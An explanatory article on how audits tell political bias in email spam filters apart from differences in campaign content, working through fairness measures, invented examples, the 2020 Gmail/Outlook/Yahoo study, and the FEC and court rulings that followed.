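# Do Unequal Outcomes Show Political Bias in AI? How Audits Separate Biased Models from Differences in Content

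## What would it mean for a classifier to treat political groups unequally?

Researchers study whether software that sorts, ranks or writes text favours one side of politics, which is also a matter of ongoing public dispute. This software includes email spam filters, moderation tools that remove social media posts, algorithms that rank news feeds, and chatbots. In an audit, researchers send inputs to a system, or collect its decisions from outside, and compare how it treats the left and the right. They often find a difference. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) found that during the 2020 US election Gmail marked 67.6% of emails from right-wing candidates as spam, compared with 8.2% of emails from left-wing candidates.

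A difference like that has two possible explanations. The filter may have treated similar emails differently depending on the party that sent them, or the parties may have sent different kinds of email and the filter applied the same rule to all of them. Both can contribute to the difference, in any proportion.

An *outcome gap* is the difference between two political groups in how often a system gives a certain result, such as the share of their emails that lands in spam. An *input difference* is a difference in what the groups send or do that can change the result. *Unequal treatment* means giving different results for inputs that are alike in every way that should affect the result. Deciding what should affect the result is a value judgement, so people who agree on all the figures can still disagree about whether a system treats the groups unequally.

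### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. A spam filter, for example, sorts emails into spam and not spam, typically in two steps. It first computes a score from the email's features, which are anything about the email that the program can detect, such as the words, the sending address, the server, and the record of past complaints. Then it compares the score with a threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for software developers, describes a filter whose score represents the probability, from 0 to 1, that an email is spam. If one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51, the filter flags both at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first at a threshold of 0.95.

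Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write the same thing in symbols. Let x stand for the features of an item, s(x) for its score, t for the threshold and d(x) for the decision:

d(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

Here 1 means the filter flags the email. The score is a kind of prediction, and the operator chooses the threshold based on which mistake it would rather make. A provider that thinks losing a legitimate email is worse than letting spam into the inbox will set a high threshold.

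The choice of threshold can change which messages a commercial filter catches, even when the messages and their scores stay the same. Microsoft gives each message from a bulk sender a "bulk complaint level" from 0 to 9, where 1 to 3 means that the sender generates few complaints and 8 or 9 means that it generates many. The default policy sends messages at level 7 or above to the junk folder. An administrator can lower the threshold to 6 by choosing the "standard" preset, or to 5 by choosing the "strict" preset, which puts the messages in quarantine. A campaign whose mail is at level 6 therefore passes this check under the default policy but fails it under the standard preset. If one party's senders clustered at level 6 and the other party's at level 4, switching from the default to the standard preset would create a large outcome gap, even though neither setting refers to party.

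Filters also make mistakes, and the two kinds have different victims. A *false positive* is a legitimate email that the filter sends to spam. A *false negative* is a spam email that it lets into the inbox. The rates are:

- false positive rate = P(flag | not spam), the share of legitimate emails that the filter flags
- false negative rate = P(no flag | spam), the share of spam emails that the filter misses

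P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "among". The false positive rate divides by all the legitimate mail, so it doesn't directly measure what fraction of the spam folder is there by mistake. Raising the threshold generally lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, because the filter flags less legitimate mail and less spam.

The last ingredient is the *base rate*, the share of a group's emails that truly are spam. Together with the two error rates it fixes how often the filter flags the group:

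P(flag) = base rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Suppose a filter catches 90% of spam and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate mail, whoever the sender is. If 40% of one group's mail is spam, the filter flags 39% of that group's mail. If 10% of another group's mail is spam, it flags 13.5% of theirs. The flag rates differ by more than 25 percentage points even though the error rates are the same for both groups.

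All of this assumes that someone can judge which emails are truly spam. Auditors call that independent judgement the *reference standard*, and email has more than one possible standard. Iqbal and colleagues report that Google counts any content the user does not want as spam. They also cite an older research definition that is narrower, covering only mass mail with no current relation to the recipient. If a voter signs up for a candidate's newsletter but no longer wants it by October, the October emails are spam under Google's definition and arguably legitimate under the older one. A party's base rate therefore depends on which definition the auditor uses.

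### Three quantities that share the name "bias"

People who say that a filter is biased against party A may have any of three quantities in mind. The simplest is the outcome gap:

P(flag | A) − P(flag | B)

The gap in spam rates is how much more often A's mail ends up in spam than B's. It has several names in the technical literature, including "total variation" in *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024), and a gap of zero is called "statistical parity". To calculate the gap, an auditor needs only each sender's party and the number of emails in each folder. The gap matters whatever its cause, because a campaign that loses most of its mail to the spam folder loses readers and donations. Iqbal and colleagues use "bias" in this sense when they report their main results. They then ask, as a separate research question, whether the sender's affiliation alone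 makes a difference among emails with very similar attributes.

A second meaning is a gap in error rates, for instance in false positives:

P(flag | not spam, A) − P(flag | not spam, B)

This measure compares false positive rates, the share of each group's legitimate mail that the filter wrongly marks as spam. A matching measure compares the share of each group's spam that the filter misses. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, defends comparing false positive rates because it shows who bears the burden of a system's mistakes. That is reasonable to want to know, but the comparison has every weakness of the reference standard. It also conflicts with other attractive measures. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) notes that a system usually cannot have equal false positive rates and also be calibrated, which roughly means that a given score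 signals the same risk in every group.

The third quantity is the *direct effect of affiliation*. It is the change in the result if only the affiliation changed and the other specified inputs stayed fixed. Write D(A, x) for the probability that the filter flags an email with other features x when party A is the sender, and D(B, x) for the probability when party B is the sender of an email with those same features. Then:

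direct effect = average over x of [ D(A, x) − D(B, x) ]

A spam filter treats two parties unequally if some emails would have been filtered differently had the other party sent them. A mailbox can't show this directly, because it records only what happened to each email with its actual sender. An auditor has to construct the missing comparison by running an experiment or finding a close enough match. The result can also depend on which emails are averaged, since a filter might penalise party A's fundraising appeals but not its newsletters.

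Corbett-Davies and Goel give a stricter, all-or-nothing version called "anti-classification". It requires d(x) = d(x′) for any two items whose features are the same apart from the protected ones, which here would mean party. They do not think a fair system must always satisfy it. In criminal justice, for example, women typically reoffend violently less often than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores gender overstates the danger women pose. Similarly, suppose people who sign up with party A enjoy urgent appeals and people who sign up with party B detest them. A filter that used party as a feature would then make fewer mistakes, as judged by the recipients. An email provider would find such a filter hard to defend in public, and affiliation would have a direct effect on its decisions by construction. Violating anti-classification does not by itself establish that the filter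 is unfair.

The outcome gap and the direct effect can be close in size or far apart. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) analyzes a standard income dataset in which women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income. Under the paper's causal assumptions, about 16 of those points are a direct effect of gender. Most of the gap is direct in this case, but it may not be in others.

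### Two invented filters

Suppose party A and party B both send "aggressive" solicitations, with urgent deadlines and promises of tripled donations, and "ordinary" mail without them. Aggressive solicitations make up 70% of A's emails and 30% of B's. The filter flags 80% of aggressive mail and 10% of ordinary mail, regardless of which party sent it.

The filter flags 59% for A (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10%) and 31% for B (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10%).

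The outcome gap is 28 points, but the classifier treats the parties equally if the two kinds of mail capture everything that should count. An aggressive email faces the same odds whichever party sends it, so Party A could close the gap by writing the way B does.

Unequal error rates are also an unreliable sign of unequal treatment. Suppose also that recipients do not want 90% of the aggressive mail and 20% of the ordinary mail, regardless of party, and that within each kind the filter cannot tell wanted mail from unwanted. Then 31% of A's emails are wanted, and the filter wrongly flags 8% of A's total, which is a false positive rate of about 26%. For B, 59% of emails are wanted and the filter wrongly flags the same 8% of the total, a rate of about 14%. A's legitimate mail therefore goes to spam nearly twice as often as B's, even though the filter applies one rule to everybody. The filter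 also misses about 26% of A's unwanted mail and 44% of B's. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe such differences as an expected consequence of accurate scoring whenever the underlying risk differs between groups. Someone who looked only at false positives would conclude that the filter is hard on A, and someone who looked only at false negatives would conclude that it is lenient toward B, but both differences come from the mix of mail each party sends.

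Now take a different filter and a different pair of campaigns.

| | Share of A's mail | Flagged, from A | Share of B's mail | Flagged, from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 30% | 65% | 60% | 50% |
| Ordinary | 70% | 15% | 40% | 0% |
| All mail | 100% | 30% | 100% | 30% |

By the same arithmetic as before, the filter flags 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 15% = 30% of A's emails and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30% of B's. The outcome gap is zero because A's mail is milder, even though the filter treats A worse by 15 points in each category. If the filter treated A's emails as it treats B's, it would flag 15% of them, half of what it actually flags.

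A difference in content can also make the bias appear to run in the opposite direction. If the aggressive share of A's mail fell further, to 20%, and everything else in the table stayed the same, the filter would flag 25% of A's mail and 30% of B's. A newspaper that compared these totals would report that the filter favors A.

A classifier can therefore produce an outcome gap while treating groups equally, as the first filter does, or treat them unequally without producing a gap, as the second does. Raw percentages are a reason to look further, even when they are equal.

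*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) makes the first half of the point more formally, using a university instead of a mail filter. In one model of its admissions, the university ignores gender and admits 80% of applicants to the sciences and 10% of applicants to the arts and humanities, but 70% of men and only 50% of women apply to the sciences. In the other model, the university ignores the department and adds 14 percentage points to a man's chances. Both models produce the same 14-point gap in admission rates, though direct discrimination causes all of the gap in the second model and none of it in the first. A court that saw only gender and admission could not tell which model was correct, however many applications it collected. It would also need to know about the departments and how the decision uses them.

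They also prove a theorem that bears on the second filter. It shows that training a classifier until the outcome gap disappears is almost never enough to remove bias as the causal measures define it. The classifier can equalize the totals in different ways, including by adding a penalty that cancels a difference in the inputs.

### How affiliation reaches the spam folder

In the invented examples, party could influence the result only directly or through the kind of email. Real filters have many more inputs. Google's *Email sender guidelines*, which apply to anyone who emails Gmail users, describe many of them, and most concern content, the sender's conduct or the recipients' reactions.

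Content is the obvious source of unequal outcomes. The guidelines warn senders against subject lines that begin with "Re:" when the message isn't a reply, text hidden in the page's code, and display names such as "URGENT REQUEST" or "Last Chance". This style is common in campaign emails. If one party's consultants use it more than the other's, the parties will get different results from a filter that has no concept of a party.

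Conduct covers how email is sent. Gmail expects senders to authenticate their messages by publishing technical records that let it check that an email really comes from the domain it names. It tells them not to buy address lists or email people who never signed up. It also advises them to increase their volume slowly and warns that suddenly doubling it can lead to sending limits or a lower reputation. This advice is hard for a campaign to follow in late October, just before an election. *Sender reputation* is a mail provider's score for a domain or server, based on things like complaints, volume, authentication and blocklists. Senders who share a server address also share its reputation, so one candidate's poor sending practices can hurt a careful candidate who uses the same mailing firm.

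Recipients also influence spam filtering. When users report messages as spam, the sender's reputation falls, and Gmail becomes more likely to send that sender's later messages to spam. Google asks senders to keep the rate of reports below 0.10% and never to reach 0.30%. Microsoft's complaint level is also based on user reports.

Statisticians call a variable of this sort a *mediator* because it lies on the causal path from affiliation to the result. Suppose a party's campaigns all take the advice of one consultant, who tells them to buy email lists. Recipients on those lists complain, the complaints lower the reputation of the campaigns' domains, and the filter sends their mail to spam. Affiliation is a cause of the result here, because these campaigns would have fared better had they belonged to the other party and hired its consultants. But the direct effect of affiliation, with list-buying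 and everything after it held fixed, is zero, because the filter would have treated any sender with the same record the same way, political or not.

Recipients' reactions are harder to judge. People may report A's emails because there are nine of them a day, or because they cannot stand A. The filter receives the same click in both cases, so if it responds to clicks, its decisions will reflect hostility to A as well as irritation at the volume. An auditor who compares senders with equal complaint rates will find that the filter treats them equally, while an auditor who leaves complaints out of the comparison may find a penalty on A. Both can have the same data and calculate correctly, and still reach different results because they disagree about whether complaints should count. *Classification* makes the general point that the choice of what to hold fixed determines whether an analyst detects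 discrimination, and that an analyst who holds fixed the mechanism of discrimination will miss it.

### Learned behaviour, design and intent

Even a good measurement of a direct effect doesn't show how the effect got into the system. People arguing about bias in public tend to conflate three separate questions: what the classifier learned from data, what its designers decided, and what anyone wanted.

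Developers train a modern filter on past examples, and it learns whatever patterns help it predict the labels. Those patterns can include party even if no engineer supplied it as an input. *Classification* explains that many features, each only slightly correlated with membership of a group, can together identify the group with high accuracy, and that a classifier will often reconstruct group membership from the remaining features when the explicit field is removed. This would be easy in political email, where candidates' names, slogans and donation links all reveal the party. A company's assurance that its filter does not use party affiliation may accurately describe the inputs but tell the public little about how the filter behaves.

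Unequal treatment can also come from the labels used to train a classifier. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss cases in which the recorded outcome is a skewed stand-in for the real one, as when a model predicts arrests because nobody has data on offences. A spam report is a similar stand-in, since it records only that somebody clicked a button. If readers of one party's mail click more readily than other, equally annoyed readers, a filter trained on the clicks will overstate how unwanted that party's mail is.

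Design means the rules and settings that people choose, such as the Microsoft thresholds. Another example is the Gmail Verified Sender Program, described in *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails* (Horne, 2026). From 8 September 2026, the program let political committees bypass Gmail's usual spam filtering if they passed verification and security checks and kept their spam rate below 0.3%. As Horne describes them, the terms are the same for every party. The results still depend on who applies and whose recipients complain, so the program could narrow, widen or reverse an outcome gap. A designer can foresee some of these effects without choosing the rule in order to produce them.

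American discrimination law has long separated intent from effect. As Corbett-Davies and Goel summarise the law, the constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids government agents to act with a discriminatory purpose. Under the statutes on employment and housing, by contrast, a practice can be unlawful because it has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, whatever the motive. An employer's diploma requirement, for example, can be justified if it really does predict who can do the job. Party membership is generally not protected as race and sex are, so political audits use the terms of these doctrines mostly without their legal force.

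Lawyers speak of "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact", but technical authors do not all define the first term in the same way. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) defines disparate treatment as intentionally treating members of different groups differently. Plečko and Bareinboim use the term for the direct causal path from group to decision, which a system can contain without anyone having intended it. If a filter learned from its data to penalise one party's slogans, that would be disparate treatment under the second definition, but not under the first unless someone intended it.

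Outsiders can learn little about a company's motives from its filter's outputs. A company that deliberately sent one party's mail to spam could produce exactly the same spam folders as a company that carelessly trained its filter on lopsided complaints. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* similarly observes that when designers deliberately pick features that stand in for group membership, the result is statistically equivalent to disparate impact, and that it makes more sense to address the intention at the level of process and policy. In practice, that means examining how the company made its decisions and what its staff knew at the time.

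## What did the 2020 study of campaign emails show?

Iqbal and colleagues, four computer scientists at North Carolina State University, believed theirs was the first published study to look for political bias in spam filters. Within a month of its release in March 2022, Republican committees had brought it to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and the Republican National Committee (RNC) later relied on it in a lawsuit against Google. Every mailbox in the study was new, so interpreting the results requires knowing how a filter judges mail that arrives in a new mailbox.

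### How a filter sorts mail for a new account

Much of the evidence a spam filter uses, such as a message's content, its authentication and the sender's reputation, is the same for everyone who gets the message. Recipients' actions also affect where their own mail goes. In its response to the complaint to the FEC, Google (2022) explained that when a Gmail user moves a message to the spam folder, later mail from that sender generally goes there too. If the user adds the sender to a contact list, later mail generally goes to the inbox.

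A new account has no history, so the filter has only general evidence to use. According to a commentary on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, a mail system cannot tell at first whether a person signed up for a newsletter or the sender bought the address. It therefore sorts the first few messages by how other recipients have treated that sender. Letting every sender's first message through would not work, because spammers would exploit it immediately.

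### The accounts and the raw results

Iqbal and colleagues opened 102 email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They gave the invented owners different combinations of age, gender and names associated with particular ethnic groups, but none of these affected the filtering. A script found and filled in the sign-up form on each campaign's website, and the researchers filled in the form by hand when the script failed. The accounts subscribed to emails from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates, for a total of 126 campaigns on the left and 110 on the right. They received 318,108 emails between 1 July and 30 November 2020.

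The main results come from 66 accounts, 22 per service, in which the researchers never opened or moved any emails. In these accounts, Gmail sent 67.6% of the right's emails and 8.2% of the left's to spam, as already quoted. Outlook sent most emails from both sides to spam, but more of the left's (95.8%) than the right's (75.4%). Yahoo also flagged the left's emails more often, by 14.2 percentage points.

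Each service sorted mail in nearly the same way across its 22 accounts. Google objected that 34 accounts are too few to support conclusions about a service with 1.5 billion users, but the number of senders is a more important limitation. Additional untouched accounts would have received the same campaigns' mail, and the service would probably have sorted it the same way. If a few prolific Republican campaigns had poor reputations with Gmail, the effect would have appeared in all 22 Gmail accounts.

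Gmail's gap also grew as the election approached, because the share of Republican mail in spam rose while the Democratic share stayed under 15%. In weeks when a party sent more mail, Gmail tended to flag a larger share of it, and the relationship was about equally strong for both parties (correlations of 0.44 for the right and 0.45 for the left, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). A filter that reacts to volume or to annoyed recipients would produce this pattern, but so would anything else that changed as the election neared, such as more desperate wording.

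The three services filtered mail from the same campaigns but differed in which party's emails they marked as spam more often. This counts against the simplest content explanation, that Republican emails were so clearly spam-like that any competent filter would flag more of them. It does not establish that any of the filters treated the parties unequally, because each service learns from different users and can weigh the same features differently.

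### How 59 points became "820 percent"

In the preprint's summary, Iqbal and colleagues wrote that Gmail marked "59.3% more" emails from the right as spam. This figure is the difference between two percentages, so it should have been in percentage points. Axios then reported in *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) that Gmail was "more than 50% more likely" to mark a Republican email as spam. Gmail actually marked 8 in 100 Democratic emails and 68 in 100 Republican emails as spam, but a reader would reasonably take Axios's wording to mean that the Republican figure was about 12 in 100.

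In *Illegal In-Kind Contributions Made by Google to Biden For President*, the RNC, NRSC and NRCC (2022) overstated the difference when they told the FEC that Gmail flagged Republican emails at "more than an 820% higher rate". (The NRSC and NRCC are the Republican Party's campaign committees for the Senate and the House.) The Republican rate of 67.6% was 824% of the Democratic rate of 8.2%, which makes it 724% higher.

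The complaint compared this figure with "27%" for Outlook and "14%" for Yahoo to show that Gmail was an outlier. The Outlook figure is also a ratio, since 95.8 is 27% higher than 75.4, but the Yahoo figure is a difference in percentage points. The comparison therefore mixes two measures that can make the same data look very different.

Gmail did have the largest gap in percentage points. Ratios are less stable, because they depend on which folder one counts:

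| | Gmail | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in spam rates | 59.4 points, against the right | 20.4 points, against the left |
| Ratio of spam rates | 8.2 to 1, against the right | 1.3 to 1, against the left |
| Ratio of inbox rates | 2.8 to 1, favouring the left | 5.9 to 1, favouring the right |

On Outlook, 4.2% of Democratic emails reached the inbox, compared with 24.6% of Republican ones. A Democratic committee could have accurately announced that Outlook delivered Republican emails to the inbox at nearly six times the rate of Democratic ones.

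### Matching similar emails

None of these figures shows whether the filters were biased or the emails themselves differed. Iqbal and colleagues recognised that the ideal test would have candidates of both parties send identical emails, but they could not control what campaigns sent. Instead they used *propensity score matching*, a statistical method for finding comparable cases when researchers cannot assign them to groups at random.

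The method starts with a "treatment" group and a "control" group, terms borrowed from medical trials. Iqbal and colleagues put the party that fared worse in the treatment group, which meant Republicans on Gmail and Democrats on Outlook and Yahoo. They then described every email by a set of measured features and fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict which group an email came from. The predicted probability is the email's propensity score:

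e = P(treatment group | features) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)))

Each x is a feature and each b is its learned weight. The model predicts the sender's party, not whether the email went to spam. On Gmail, an email with a score of 0.9 has features much more typical of Republican mail than of Democratic mail. The researchers added a *lasso* penalty, which shrinks the weights and can set those of nearly useless features to zero.

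The next step is to pair each treatment email with the control email that has the closest score, as long as the two scores differ by less than a limit called the *caliper*:

caliper = κ × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure of how spread out they are, and κ is a multiplier the researchers initially set to 0.2. If σ were 0.25, the caliper would be 0.05, and an email scoring 0.60 could pair only with one scoring between 0.55 and 0.65. The researchers excluded any treatment email that had no partner within the caliper.

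To check the result, they calculated the *standardised mean difference* between the matched groups:

SMD = (mean score in treatment − mean score in control) / √((variance in treatment + variance in control) / 2)

They accepted a match if this figure was between −0.1 and 0.1, meaning that the groups' average scores differed by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. Otherwise, they lowered κ by 0.02 and tried again. Once they had an acceptable match, they compared the two groups' spam rates.

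They went through this procedure seven times for each service. One match used ten features of an email's format:

- the numbers of words, sentences, upper-case words and special characters
- the number of images and two different counts of links
- a readability score and the number of mentions of social media platforms
- whether the subject line began with "Re:" or "Fwd:"

The other six matches were based on vocabulary. Arunesh Mathur and colleagues had earlier analysed more than 105,000 campaign emails, identified 65 topics, and grouped them into six categories: campaigns and events, political issues, voter mobilisation, fundraising, ceremonial niceties, and miscellaneous. For each topic, they listed the 15 words most likely to appear in it and 15 words that were both frequent in it and distinctive of it. Iqbal and colleagues counted how often each email used the words on each list, giving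 them two features per topic. They then ran a separate match for each category.

After matching, all three services leaned the same way as before, and most of the gaps stayed fairly close to the raw ones. Gmail's gap shrank most in the matches on campaigns and events (by 17.1) and on political issues (by 16.2). These figures appear to be percentage points, although the paper uses a percent sign. Gmail's gap was still above 40 points in both matches.

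Iqbal and colleagues traced these two reductions to Republican emails about South Carolina, its senator Lindsey Graham, and the "radical left". Gmail had sent almost all of these emails to spam. Democrats sent very few emails on the same topics, so most of the Republican ones had no match and dropped out of the comparison. Because of this failure of overlap, the matched gap describes only emails that had a counterpart on the other side. It doesn't show what Gmail would have done with a Democratic email written like the ones about Graham.

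### Does the matched gap show an effect of affiliation?

Iqbal and colleagues concluded in the preprint that the sender's affiliation "appears to play some role" in the filters' decisions. In the published conference version, they softened this to "may play some role", which is closer to what the evidence supports.

The format match is evidence against the popular explanation that Gmail mainly marked emails as spam because of capital letters, exclamation marks and fake replies. If that were true, the gap should have shrunk considerably when comparing emails that were alike in those respects, and it did not. It is much harder to conclude from this that affiliation had a direct effect.

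The researchers never matched emails on all the features together. Suppose a filter ignores party but adds 30 percentage points to an email's chance of going to spam if its format is loud, and another 30 if it asks for money. Suppose also that 80% of party A's emails are loud and 80% ask for money, that both figures are 20% for party B, and that the two traits are unrelated within each party. The raw gap is 36 points. Matching on either trait alone leaves a gap of 18 points, while matching on both leaves none. Separate matches would therefore show a gap every time, even though the filter has no party bias. Gmail's gap changed less than this in most of the matches, so the features together look less likely to explain all of it, but the study cannot rule that out.

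The check on match quality is also limited, because two emails can have the same propensity score without resembling each other. If the model adds 0.1 for each upper-case word and 0.5 for each image, an email with 20 upper-case words and no images gets the same score as one with four images and no upper-case words. In a large sample these differences should average out if the model is good, and researchers usually confirm this by comparing the groups feature by feature. Iqbal and colleagues write that the features were very similar after matching, but the SMD they define and the histograms they present cover only the score.

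The most serious problem is that the researchers left out sender reputation. The only sender attribute they had was the address of the server that sent each email. More than 80% of Republican mail went through BlueHornet, Acoustic, Amazon SES and MailGun, and more than 80% of Democratic mail went through Blue State Digital, NGP VAN, Amazon SES and MailGun. The researchers did not match emails on server address because these companies are among the largest mailing firms in the world, and they thought it highly unlikely that a filter would mark an email as spam just for coming from one of their servers. In the conference version, they added that no email had failed SPF or DKIM, two standard authentication checks, and that only 0.23% had failed a third, DMARC.

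Google wrongly told the FEC that the study had not examined whether senders were authenticated. The version of the paper attached to the complaint reports these checks. But the company was right that the study missed other important properties of senders. A campaign can authenticate its mail and still send it to people who never signed up. A mailing firm's size also doesn't guarantee that its customers behave well, and each campaign's domain can have its own record. In the limitations section of the conference version, Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how many emails a campaign sent, how long it had been active, or how many users marked a given email as spam, all of which are central to a sender's reputation.

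They could have partly fixed this problem with the data they had. Amazon SES and MailGun both carried mail for both parties, so comparing only emails sent through one of those firms would have removed the difference between mailing firms, though not the difference between domains.

The researchers suggest in their conclusion that the filters may have learned from voters who marked campaign emails as spam, and then flagged similar emails for other people. They also write that they have "no reason to believe" the companies deliberately tried to influence voters. If the filters did learn from complaints, reputation was a mediator, and a gap that remains after matching on format and vocabulary would include its effect.

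### What happened when the accounts reacted

Iqbal and colleagues used the other 36 accounts to test how the filters respond to the owner of a mailbox. On each service they read every email in four accounts, daily from 3 August. In four more they moved everything from the inbox to the spam folder every five days from 13 September, and in the last four they moved everything from spam to the inbox on the same schedule. Reading made almost no difference on any service. Moving emails had a large effect on Gmail:

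| Gmail accounts | Right's emails in spam | Left's emails in spam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 67.6% | 8.2% | 59.4 points |
| After five moves from inbox to spam | 83.9% | 54.2% | 29.7 points |
| After five moves from spam to inbox | 5.34% | 0% | 5.34 points |

The study's "bias index" summarises such changes by dividing the gap in the active accounts by the gap in the untouched accounts. A value below 1 means the gap shrank. By the figures above, the index for Gmail is about 0.5 after moving emails to spam and 0.09 after rescuing them. Iqbal and colleagues describe both as gains in fairness. The first is an odd gain, since neither party's emails reached more readers and the gap halved mainly because Gmail sent over six times as large a share of Democratic emails to spam as in the untouched accounts.

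Filtering on Outlook and Yahoo hardly changed when the researchers moved emails out of the spam folder. Outlook's spam rate fell by 5 percentage points for emails from the left and 8.3 for emails from the right, so the gap widened slightly. Yahoo's gap nearly disappeared when the researchers moved emails into the spam folder. They therefore found no action they could recommend to users that would reduce the gap on every service.

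Four accounts per action is a small number, as Google pointed out, but a fall from 67.6% to 5.34% is hard to explain by chance. The untouched accounts represent a person who signs up for campaign mail and then does nothing. That makes them a fair test of Gmail's default, which matters because people rarely look in their spam folders. They do not represent a committed supporter who adds the candidate to a contact list or moves messages out of spam, and no ordinary voter subscribes to 236 campaigns from both parties.

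The experiment also did not settle whether users caused the gap. The RNC, NRSC and NRCC argued that it had tested Google's explanation, user preferences, and that the explanation "falls flat" because some of the gap remained. But the researchers varied only what each account's owner did. The habits of all other Gmail users, which shape a sender's reputation, were the same for every account, so the experiment could not have detected their effect.

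### Variation within a party

Gmail can also sort mail differently for politicians in the same party, which a party average doesn't show. The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, published a smaller test in 2020. Its journalists opened one Gmail account in October 2019, signed up for mail from 231 politicians and political groups, and left the messages unopened until February 2020. They analysed 5,134 emails from 171 senders. Gmail put about 11% in the primary inbox, 50% in the "promotions" tab and 40% in spam.

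The rates for presidential candidates varied enormously:

| Candidate | Party nomination sought | Emails | In spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | Democratic | 111 | 1.8% |
| Amy Klobuchar | Democratic | 312 | 8.3% |
| Joe Biden | Democratic | 91 | 14.3% |
| Andrew Yang | Democratic | 69 | 49.3% |
| Kamala Harris | Democratic | 123 | 65.0% |
| Beto O'Rourke | Democratic | 46 | 80.4% |
| Bill Weld | Republican | 103 | 68.0% |
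| Joe Walsh | Republican | 91 | 94.5% |

Sanders and O'Rourke were almost 79 points apart, a larger gap than the one between the parties in the NC State study. Both were seeking the same party's nomination, so party cannot explain the difference, and something about the individual senders or their emails must have caused it. If results vary this much within a party, a few senders whose emails were badly placed could change the party's average substantially.

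The average also depends on how it is calculated. Pooling all the Democratic contenders' emails gives a spam rate of 22%, while averaging the individual rates of the eleven contenders who sent more than 40 emails gives 29%. The pooled figure is lower partly because Klobuchar sent the most mail and Gmail rarely flagged it. Iqbal and colleagues' headline rates are also pooled, so they give more weight to the campaigns that sent the most emails.

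Of the emails from Weld and Walsh combined, 80% went to spam. That is about 58 points above the pooled Democratic rate, a gap close to the NC State figure for Gmail. It would be rash to call this a replication, because the only Republicans in the comparison were two challengers to a sitting president of their own party. The journalists also signed up on Donald Trump's campaign website, but the account received no emails from his campaign.

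The Markup could not determine why Gmail treated the senders so differently. A commentator on CircleID thought the wishes of Gmail's users were enough to explain it, and said that political campaigns' mailing practices range from excellent to dreadful. The commentator is familiar with bulk email and the explanation is plausible, but the commentary includes no data on complaints to support it.

### What the Federal Election Commission decided

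American law forbids corporations to give federal candidates anything of value "for the purpose of influencing" an election. The Republican committees argued that Google broke this law in 2020 because suppressing their candidates' emails was an illegal contribution to Joe Biden and other Democrats. In January 2023 the FEC, which enforces the law, found no reason to believe that Google had broken it. The FEC's case page, *MUR #7991*, records a vote of 6–0.

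The FEC's decision in *MUR 7991* (2023) depended on why Google filters spam. The FEC reasoned that a service can benefit a candidate without being a contribution if the company provides it for a genuine commercial reason, and it accepted that Google filters spam to keep Gmail safe and attractive to users. That reason would have decided the matter even if the study was rigorous enough to establish a disparate impact, which the FEC was willing to presume for the sake of argument. The FEC also noted that Google had not specifically explained why the study found such a difference.

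The FEC wrote that the study suggested "only a correlation" between a campaign's affiliation and the chance of being flagged, and that it made no findings about the reasons. This slightly undersells the research, because the FEC's summary leaves out the matching, which was an attempt to get beyond a raw correlation. The omission hardly matters for the legal question, though, since even a well-measured direct effect of affiliation would not show what Google intended. The FEC also cited one of the researchers, Muhammad Shahzad, who had told the *Washington Post* that "Gmail isn't biased like the way it's being portrayed" and objected to people picking out only some of the findings.

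While the complaint was pending, the FEC allowed Google to run a pilot program that exempted registered political committees from Gmail's usual filtering. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails*, Google ended the pilot within months and said the RNC had never signed up.

### What the courts decided

The RNC's lawsuit alleged that from December 2021 Gmail sent nearly all of the RNC's emails to spam at the end of each month, when its fundraising is most successful. The RNC cited the NC State study as evidence that Google was acting on political hostility, although the study had not included emails from the RNC.

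Judge Daniel Calabretta of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the suit in August 2023, with permission to amend part of it. In *Republican National Committee v. Google, Inc* (2023), he called it "a close case". Section 230, a federal law, protects online services that filter objectionable material in good faith, so the RNC had to allege facts that made bad faith plausible. Calabretta held that the study provided "some evidence" of bad faith but was not enough on its own. The study attributed no motive to Google and found a political lean in all three services.

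The judge also noted that Gmail had responded faster than the other services to users' actions, and inferred that user input was a more plausible cause of the gap than bad faith. That inference goes further than the experiment, because Iqbal and colleagues had shown only that Gmail responds to the account owner's actions, and the judge's explanation also requires it to respond to other people's complaints. Based on Google's own description, it very probably does, but the study did not measure how much of the gap those complaints explain.

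The RNC had damaged its own case with a test. It sent two sets of emails with the same content and sender, which differed only in their links to versions of its donation page. One set reached inboxes at a normal rate, and almost all of the other went to spam. Calabretta reasoned that if Google were discriminating by affiliation, neither set should have got through, and the RNC's lawyer conceded that the test did not support the claim that Google filtered by sender or political content. The test shows that a technical detail can determine whether an email goes to spam when the party and text stay the same. It rules out a blanket block on the RNC, but not a smaller penalty for affiliation that sends an email to spam only when something else about it is also suspect.

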